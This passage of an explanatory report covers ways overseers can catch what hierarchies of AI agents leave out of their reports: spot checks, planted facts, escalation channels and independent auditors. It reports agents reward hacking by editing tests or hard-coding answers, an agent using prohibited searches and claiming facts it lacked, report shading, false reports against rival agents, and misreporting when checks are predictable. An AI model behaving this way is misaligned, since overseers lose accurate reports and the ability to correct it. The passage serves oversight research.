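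These duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. They will apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in products regulated under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. A review of payments software probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

Zhao points out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. A company could therefore log every event and still give its overseer a page with no links to the log. Article 14 addresses the problem more directly, because a person who sees only "payments passed" can hardly understand what the tests didn't cover.

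### Storage, privacy and reading time

Storage is the smallest cost. The 1.5 million tokens in the payments review are about 6 megabytes of text. Even if the full tool outputs were ten times as long, keeping them would cost less than a cent a month at ordinary cloud prices. Screenshots and recordings take up much more space.

Privacy is a better reason not to keep everything. Records of payment tests may contain customers' names and card details, and a complete archive puts them all in one place. Passing records between agents spreads them further. Reid and colleagues cite a test in which models that summarized meetings leaked private information about 40 percent of the time, despite explicit instructions to protect it. They recommend giving agents placeholders and having a trusted program fill in the real values only where the recipient is allowed to see them. Placeholders would not hide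 the refund finding, because the overseer needs the currencies and the amounts but not the customers' names.

A company can also delete personal data without breaking a tamper-evident log. In the *aiAuthZ* design, the operator erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their fingerprints, so the chain can still be verified. An auditor can then confirm that an entry existed but can no longer read it, even by following a source link. The company should therefore keep the evidence for a release decision for at least as long as it may need to explain that decision.

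Reading the full record is a much bigger burden than storing it, and links greatly reduce the reading. A 500-token page has room for about 20 statements. If the overseer needs three minutes to check each one against its source, the whole page takes an hour, compared with 75 hours for all the records. But if the page omits the refund failures, the overseer could check every link and still not learn about them.

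## Spot checks, seeded facts and channels that skip a layer

Source links can't reveal omissions, so an overseer needs other ways to find out what the layers below have dropped. The overseer can compare some reports with the records, plant facts and see which ones arrive, or open a channel that bypasses the coordinators. Researchers have tried some of these methods on AI agents, while others come from the study of human organizations and have only been proposed for agents.

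### Drill-down checks

A drill-down check compares one report with the record it is based on. The auditor should first read the record and list the findings that could affect the overseer's decision, then read the report and mark which of those findings it includes. An auditor who starts with the report will probably look for evidence of what it claims and overlook what it leaves out.

The auditor should also count the checks they couldn't complete, because they could miss the worst cases if they treat unreadable records as clean. In one CtxGap test, eight outputs were missing and the saved results didn't show why, so Xu and colleagues excluded them rather than guess at their contents.

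*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) includes a real audit of this kind. The benchmark gives agents analytical tasks with several stages, and at some points the agent should hold back because the evidence is invalid. In a blinded audit, experts examined 60 samples of work by 11 agents. Where agents should have held back, they acted on the invalid evidence in an estimated 47 percent of reports (interval 31 to 61 percent). The interval is wide because only 40 of the samples contained such a point. Three models that judged the reports agreed only moderately with the experts and disagreed with one another about the rate, so the researchers used the experts' figures.

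### How many checks are enough

Suppose a share p of all reports hides something material, and a check of such a report finds it with probability d. A check of a randomly chosen report then succeeds with probability pd and fails with probability 1 − pd. If the checks are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − pd)^n, so

P(at least one hit) = 1 − (1 − pd)^n

If 2 percent of reports hide something material and a check finds it 70 percent of the time, pd is 0.014. With 25 checks, the chance of a hit is only 30 percent. For a 95 percent chance, 0.986^n has to fall to 0.05, which gives

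n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.986 ≈ 212.5

or 213 checks. A person needs about three hours to read one worker's record, so 213 checks would take about 640 hours. A model reads faster, but it may also miss more in a long record. If d falls to 35 percent, the number of checks doubles to 427.

These checks are good for estimating a rate. If 2 percent of the company's reports hide something material, 213 checks will on average include about four of those reports and detect the problem in three. If the checks find none, the company can be fairly confident that the rate is below 2 percent, provided that d really is 70 percent. It could use the same method to compare two coordinators or to see whether new instructions have helped.

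But random checks will probably miss a single serious omission. If only one report in 10,000 hides a serious fault, 213 random checks have about a 1.5 percent chance of finding it. In the payments review, suppose one of the 25 workers left out the refund failures and the overseer checks five workers' reports at random. The chance of finding the omission is 5/25 × 0.7, or 14 percent. Even an overseer who checks all 25 reports has a 30 percent chance of missing it.

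Checks also raise false alarms. If an auditor wrongly objects to 5 percent of sound reports, 213 checks will produce about ten false alarms along with the three real findings, and someone has to tell them apart.

### Choosing reports by risk

An overseer can improve these odds by checking the reports most likely to have omissions. Suppose a program searches the test logs and finds failed tests in five of the 25. Checking those five workers' reports takes no more work than checking five at random, but the refund worker's report is certain to be included, so the chance of finding the omission rises from 14 to 70 percent.

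This rule fails when a problem leaves no failed test, for example because a worker never tried a second currency. The overseer should therefore reserve some checks for reports chosen at random. Random checks also give a direct estimate of how common omissions are, whereas a sample of risky reports overstates their frequency. *DMAIC-Bench* avoided this bias by sampling different kinds of cases separately and weighting the results to match the full set.

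Waiting for complaints is a poor way to choose which reports to check. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, reports were only 1.6 percentage points less complete when a developer later corrected the code. The number of actions in a session was a better predictor, but long sessions score lower on the study's measure almost automatically.

In *BRA-Audit*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a more general rule for placing a limited number of checks while a team of agents works. A message's weight is the time since the agent that wrote it was last checked, multiplied by the number of messages it can affect, including itself. The program places checks where they protect later messages from the most unchecked weight.

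If the same time has passed since every agent's last check in the payments review, that time can be counted as 1. A worker's report can affect three documents (itself, the coordinator's report and the final page), so it has a weight of 3. A coordinator's report has a weight of 2. Checking a worker's report protects two later documents, so its score is 2 × 3 = 6. Checking a coordinator's report and the five reports beneath it protects only the final page, but their combined weight is 2 + 5 × 3 = 17, so the score is 17. Under the rule, checks would therefore start with the coordinators.

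In the experiment, a fifth of the agents were told to insert errors, which lowered accuracy on a set of reasoning questions from 92 to 39 percent. Checking 40 percent of the candidate messages brought accuracy back up to 86 percent under this rule and 82 percent under random placement. On open-ended research tasks, the rule scored 0.90 and random placement scored 0.82. Checking everything helped slightly more on the reasoning questions but gave no further improvement on the research tasks. It also raised the false-alarm rate on clean runs from about 5 percent to between 12 and 16 percent. The inserted errors were mostly false or misleading content, and the scores measured the finished task, so the rule might be less effective at finding omissions.

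*Beyond Autonomy* (2026) also found that too much checking can do harm. It describes a company system that gives riskier tasks more checks. Applying the full set of checks to every task raised costs by 139 percent and slightly lowered the success rate. But the system still needed the agent that verifies finished work, because 15.1 percent of the tasks that workers marked as complete were actually unfinished.

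### Seeded facts

In an ordinary drill-down check, the auditor has to work out what the report should have contained. With a seeded fact, they know in advance. Someone outside the hierarchy plants a known fact at the bottom, such as a refund test rigged to fail in one currency, and records where it is. After the review, they look for it in the worker's report, the coordinator's report and the final page. The survival rate at layer k is

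s_k = seeded facts conveyed at layer k / seeded facts conveyed at layer k − 1

where layer 0 is the record. Suppose a company plants 40 failures over a year of reviews. Thirty reach the workers' reports, 18 reach the coordinators' reports and 12 reach the final page. The survival rates are 75, 60 and 67 percent, which multiply to 30 percent. The coordinators seem to lose the largest share, but with so few facts, the 95 percent interval for their survival rate runs from about 42 to 78 percent. The company would need many more seeded facts to be sure that the coordinators are the weakest layer.

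The auditor also has to decide when a seeded fact counts as having survived. *CanaryBench* (2026), which tests whether summaries of many conversations leak private data, plants unique strings and counts those that appear word for word in the summaries. Exact matching works for leaks, but in an audit of reports it would miss a fault that a coordinator had paraphrased and would count as surviving a test number that appears without explanation. It is better to ask someone who has only the report a question about the fact, as CtxGap did.

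*Delivery, Not Storage* (Saha, 2026) describes a similar experiment, although it followed one agent repeatedly summarizing its own history, not a hierarchy. Claude Haiku 4.5 read ten invented facts, including a code for a freeze on software builds, from a file that was then deleted. The agent then audited 64 source files while the harness made it condense its history 108 times. The first summary contained none of the ten facts. Only two later summaries contained any, both written just after a search had accidentally brought the facts back into the agent's context.

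The agent's final report contained all ten facts, but the agent had recovered them by searching the harness's saved session files with commands that its instructions prohibited. An auditor who read only the report would have given it a perfect score. Saha discovered the searches by checking each summary and the full log. In a pilot run, one summary contained the words "Maintained all 10 DECAY-FACTS" but none of the facts.

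Every summary contained either all ten facts or none, so planting ten facts in one block gave little more information than planting one. A company should spread its seeded facts across different workers and tests.

A company should also repeat the test over time. In a second run, a program put the facts back into the agent's context after every summary. The next summary included them in 53 of 138 cases, but in none of the last 72. Saha can't fully explain the change. A company that tested this agent only in the first half of the run would have trusted its summaries far too much.

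### Tests that agents can recognize

Seeded facts give misleading results if they don't resemble real findings. An agent that recognizes a planted fact as a test may report it more carefully than it would a real fault, so the test overestimates how often facts survive summarization. An agent may also sensibly drop a planted fact that is irrelevant to its task, which makes the estimate too low.

Testing checkers only with obvious errors can hide a serious weakness. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) describes a software pipeline that tests its own checkers with planted false items. The checkers caught every obvious fake, such as a yield of 999,999 percent, in all 163 rounds. But in the first round they caught only a third of the subtler items, such as real events that were already over, and two thirds of the items that combined real data with a false conclusion. By the last round, after the pipeline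 had gained more checks, they caught every item of both kinds. These final scores may overstate how well the checkers would catch new kinds of errors, since the added checks could have become fitted to the planted items.

Planted facts should appear where real ones do. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) puts its plants where a company's staff normally write, such as in Slack messages and comments on support tickets. A fixed rule chooses the location, so every model is given the same plant in the same place. These plants are meant to mislead agents, but a company could use the same method to compare how two coordinators report a fault.

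Seeded facts could also reveal shading. The company could plant the same refund failure in many pairs of otherwise identical reviews, and mention in only one of each pair that it hopes to release on Friday. If the failure reached the final page less often when the agents were told about the Friday release, they would be shading their reports. The testers would have to tell the person deciding on the release which failures were planted before that person acted on the page, or a planted failure could delay a sound system.

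### Ways around a layer

In *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, Downs (1964) argues that top officials need overlapping channels and ways to bypass the middle levels, even though these look inefficient, to check how much distortion the official channel adds. Downs's 1967 book describes another countermeasure, correcting for a known bias, as when a minister discounts the forecasts of a department that always asks for too much money.

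Direct contact is the easiest of these to arrange with AI agents. The lead agent can read the five reports that one coordinator received, 7,500 tokens in all, and compare them with the coordinator's summary to see what important information the coordinator dropped or changed.

Allowing for bias takes even less effort, but someone has to know the size of the bias. Seeded facts could provide an estimate. If 30 percent of planted failures reach the final page and the page lists three real ones, the workers probably found about ten. The overseer then has reason to look for seven more but doesn't know what they are. The overseer also needs a new estimate if the company gives its coordinators new instructions, or if the coordinators learn to exaggerate to make up for the correction, as the worker in Crawford and Sobel's model would.

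Overlapping reporters give the overseer two chances to hear about a fault. In Williamson's model, three handoffs that each pass on 80 percent of findings deliver 51 percent of them to the top. If a second chain works independently, the share that arrives by at least one route is

1 − (1 − 0.512)² ≈ 0.76

or 76 percent, for roughly twice as many reports. If both chains drop the same findings, for instance because their coordinators all treat rare failures as minor, the second chain adds nothing. It also adds nothing for a finding that the worker left out, unless another worker tests the same thing.

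Evans's *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* (1984) used Williamson's model to study dual hierarchies, in which a second chain of supervision runs alongside the first. The paper credits the idea to a 1975 article by a different Evans. It simulated organizations with 3 to 11 levels and compared dual hierarchies with mentoring and with close ties between managers and their subordinates. Dual hierarchies suited small organizations and those with high staff turnover, while mentoring suited large ones with low turnover. But the paper concluded that good control at every level was essential where one person's work depends on another's.

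AI workers that start every task afresh are like employees who leave after each project, so the comparison favors a second hierarchy over mentoring. This is only an analogy, because the simulations modeled human organizations and did not include a builder who could change every worker's instructions at once.

A company could also choose reporters with different interests. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) shows mathematically that a decision maker benefits from hearing two senders with conflicting interests in public, one after the other. The first report determines how much the second has to prove, and the arrangement resists collusion between the senders. In the payments review, one agent could make the case for release, and another, rewarded for finding faults, could answer it. Both would need access to the records, because an agent that reads only the coordinators' reports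 can't raise a failure they omit.

### Escalation channels

The routes above depend on a superior looking for information. An escalation channel instead lets an agent take the initiative and report a problem past its immediate supervisor.

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested such a channel with eight coding models. The agents worked on nine programming problems with defective tests, some of which rejected correct answers. An agent in this position may reward hack, or get a good score without doing the task properly. Here it meant writing the expected answers into the code or editing the test files.

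Some agents could use a tool to report the problem to an independent authority. Some had a written policy that prohibited both kinds of cheating, and others had the tool and the policy or neither. In a separate comparison, Gomez added only a brief instruction to the prompt. Each version ran 360 times:

| What the agents had | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction | 16.9% |
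| The reporting tool | 15.0% |
| The written policy | 9.7% |
| The tool and the policy | 5.3% |

With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models stopped reward hacking. The other two, both Google Gemini models, continued, and one of them reward hacked more often with either the tool or the policy alone than with neither. The combination had no detectable effect on cost or on how many problems the agents solved.

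The tool also exposed defects, and 153 of the 154 reports that agents sent identified the actual defect. In runs with the tool, a model that monitored the agents' visible reasoning and code comments found the defect 38.2 percent of the time. Adding the agents' reports raised this to 48.3 percent, so in more than half of the runs, neither method identified the defect.

Many agents that noticed a problem didn't mention it in their answers. Agents raised a concern about the tests in their reasoning or comments in 44.3 percent of the 1,800 runs, but in their submitted answers in only 11.8 percent. They used the reporting tool in 16.4 percent of runs when they had it alone and in 26.4 percent when they also had the policy. The tool's instructions told them that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having a channel from the effect of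 being encouraged to use it.

Gomez's agents also each worked alone, whereas agents in a hierarchy could misuse the channel against one another. Gomez cites a 2026 experiment by Ye and Steinhardt in which misaligned agents filed false reports to eliminate competitors. Whoever receives a report therefore needs to know which agent sent it and check it against the log. Further training could also make agents stop using the channel, as happened with the Avalon-M1 agents, which were never rewarded for telling humans about a problem.

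The refund worker might not use the channel, because it can finish its task without doing so and may treat reporting "2 of 40" failures to the coordinator as enough. A clear rule would help, such as requiring workers to report every unexplained failure involving money to the overseer as well as the coordinator. Nobody has yet tested such a rule in a hierarchy of agents.

### When the auditor has something to lose

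An auditor may also have reasons to keep quiet. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), Jean Tirole modeled an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The supervisor sometimes gets proof of how productive the worker could be, and can hide that proof but can't forge it. If hiding it would let the worker take it easy, the worker can offer the supervisor a share of the gain. To prevent this deal, the owner has to pay the supervisor at least as much for the proof as the worker would pay to suppress it.

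This can happen among AI agents without bribes, because a shared reward has the same effect. Suppose a coordinator earns one point when its part of the payments system passes. If it reports the refund failures, it loses that point, so it gains from reporting only if a confirmed fault earns more than one point. The fault has to be confirmed in the log, because otherwise the coordinator could earn points by inventing faults. It may be simpler to give the job of finding faults to an auditor that reports to the overseer instead of the lead agent and whose score doesn't depend on whether the system passes.

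In *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (1978), Calvo and Wellisz showed that the number of levels in a hierarchy doesn't limit how large a firm can grow if employees can't tell when they are being monitored, but that loss of control may limit it if they can.

In the earlier comparison of training rewards, if admitting failure earns half a point and getting caught in a false report loses one, honesty scores better once checks catch more than a quarter of false reports. If each check catches a false report 70 percent of the time, the company has to check at least 36 percent of reports (0.25 / 0.7). An agent that can't tell which reports will be checked does best to be honest in all of them, but one that knows can safely misreport in the 64 percent that won't be.

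Deterring false reports therefore takes far more checking than estimating a rate does. A sample of 213 reports out of 10,000 would catch about 1.5 percent of false reports, and at that rate the penalty would have to be about 33 points to make honesty the better choice for the agent. The penalty also has to affect what the agent does later. It can do so during training, but a deployed agent that starts afresh each time can't learn from having been caught earlier.

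*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) describes software that logs every tool call and message and takes a snapshot of the system before and after the run. It hides the rules and checkpoints for judging the run from the agents until the run ends, so they can't prepare for a particular check. They may still guess from the task that they are being tested.

### When the auditor makes the same mistakes

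An auditor built on a model similar to the agents' may share their blind spots, so it can fail even if it has no stake in the outcome. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents can also reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently.

Suppose two auditors each miss 30 percent of omissions. If m is the share that each misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

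m² + ρ · m(1 − m)

If the auditors are independent, ρ is 0 and 9 percent gets past both of them. If ρ is 0.5, about 20 percent gets past both, and if ρ is 1, the second auditor finds nothing the first missed.

The same problem can arise between an auditor and a worker. If the worker left out the refund failures because its model tends to treat rare failures as noise, an auditor built on the same model may read the log and agree. Tests with seeded facts could miss this weakness, because an auditor might find 70 percent of the omissions somebody else planted but far fewer of those its own model would make.

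*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) gives figures from 522 sessions of a working system that reconciles financial records. In 392 of them, the first attempt contained errors. The first layer of critics caught 344 of these, or 88 percent. The next layer caught only 7 of the remaining 48, and users rejected the results of the other 41. The researchers estimate that another layer like the last would save only six sessions. The remaining errors may have been harder to find, but critics that tend to miss the same errors would produce a similar pattern.

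A company can reduce the overlap by using an auditor from a different developer, having an ordinary program check countable facts such as failed tests, and having a person do some of the checks. It should also keep the audit team small because, according to one of Downs's "laws", any attempt to control one complex organization tends to create another. If many auditors report through their own coordinator, that coordinator can leave out the refund failures too.

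### What each measure catches and costs

The costs below are for the payments review where the earlier figures allow an estimate.

| Measure | Losses it catches | Losses it misses | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random drill-down checks | Omissions and distortions in the sampled reports | Most rare, grave omissions | About three hours of reading per worker's record | Tested on agents' reports in *DMAIC-Bench* |
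| Checks chosen by risk | Losses that leave a sign, such as a failed test | Losses that leave no sign | The same per check, but fewer checks | Wang and colleagues tested it on inserted errors |
| Seeded facts | Loss of known findings, layer by layer | Losses unlike the planted ones | Creating realistic facts and removing them afterward | Saha tested one agent's summaries, not a hierarchy |
| Direct contact with workers | Findings a coordinator dropped or softened | Findings the worker left out | 1,500 tokens per worker's report | Proposal from research on human organizations |
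| Overlapping reporters or a dual hierarchy | Findings that only one chain drops | Findings that both chains drop | Up to twice as many reports | Simulations of human organizations |
| Allowance for known bias | Shading or loss of a known size | Which findings are missing | Measuring the bias | Proposal from research on human organizations |
| Escalation channel with a policy | Problems an agent recognizes and chooses to report | Problems it overlooks or dismisses | Time to read and verify the reports | Gomez tested it on agents working alone |
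| Independent, unannounced auditor | False and shaded reports | Errors the auditor shares with the agents | A separate model or person, and frequent checks if the aim is deterrence | Mostly economic theory |
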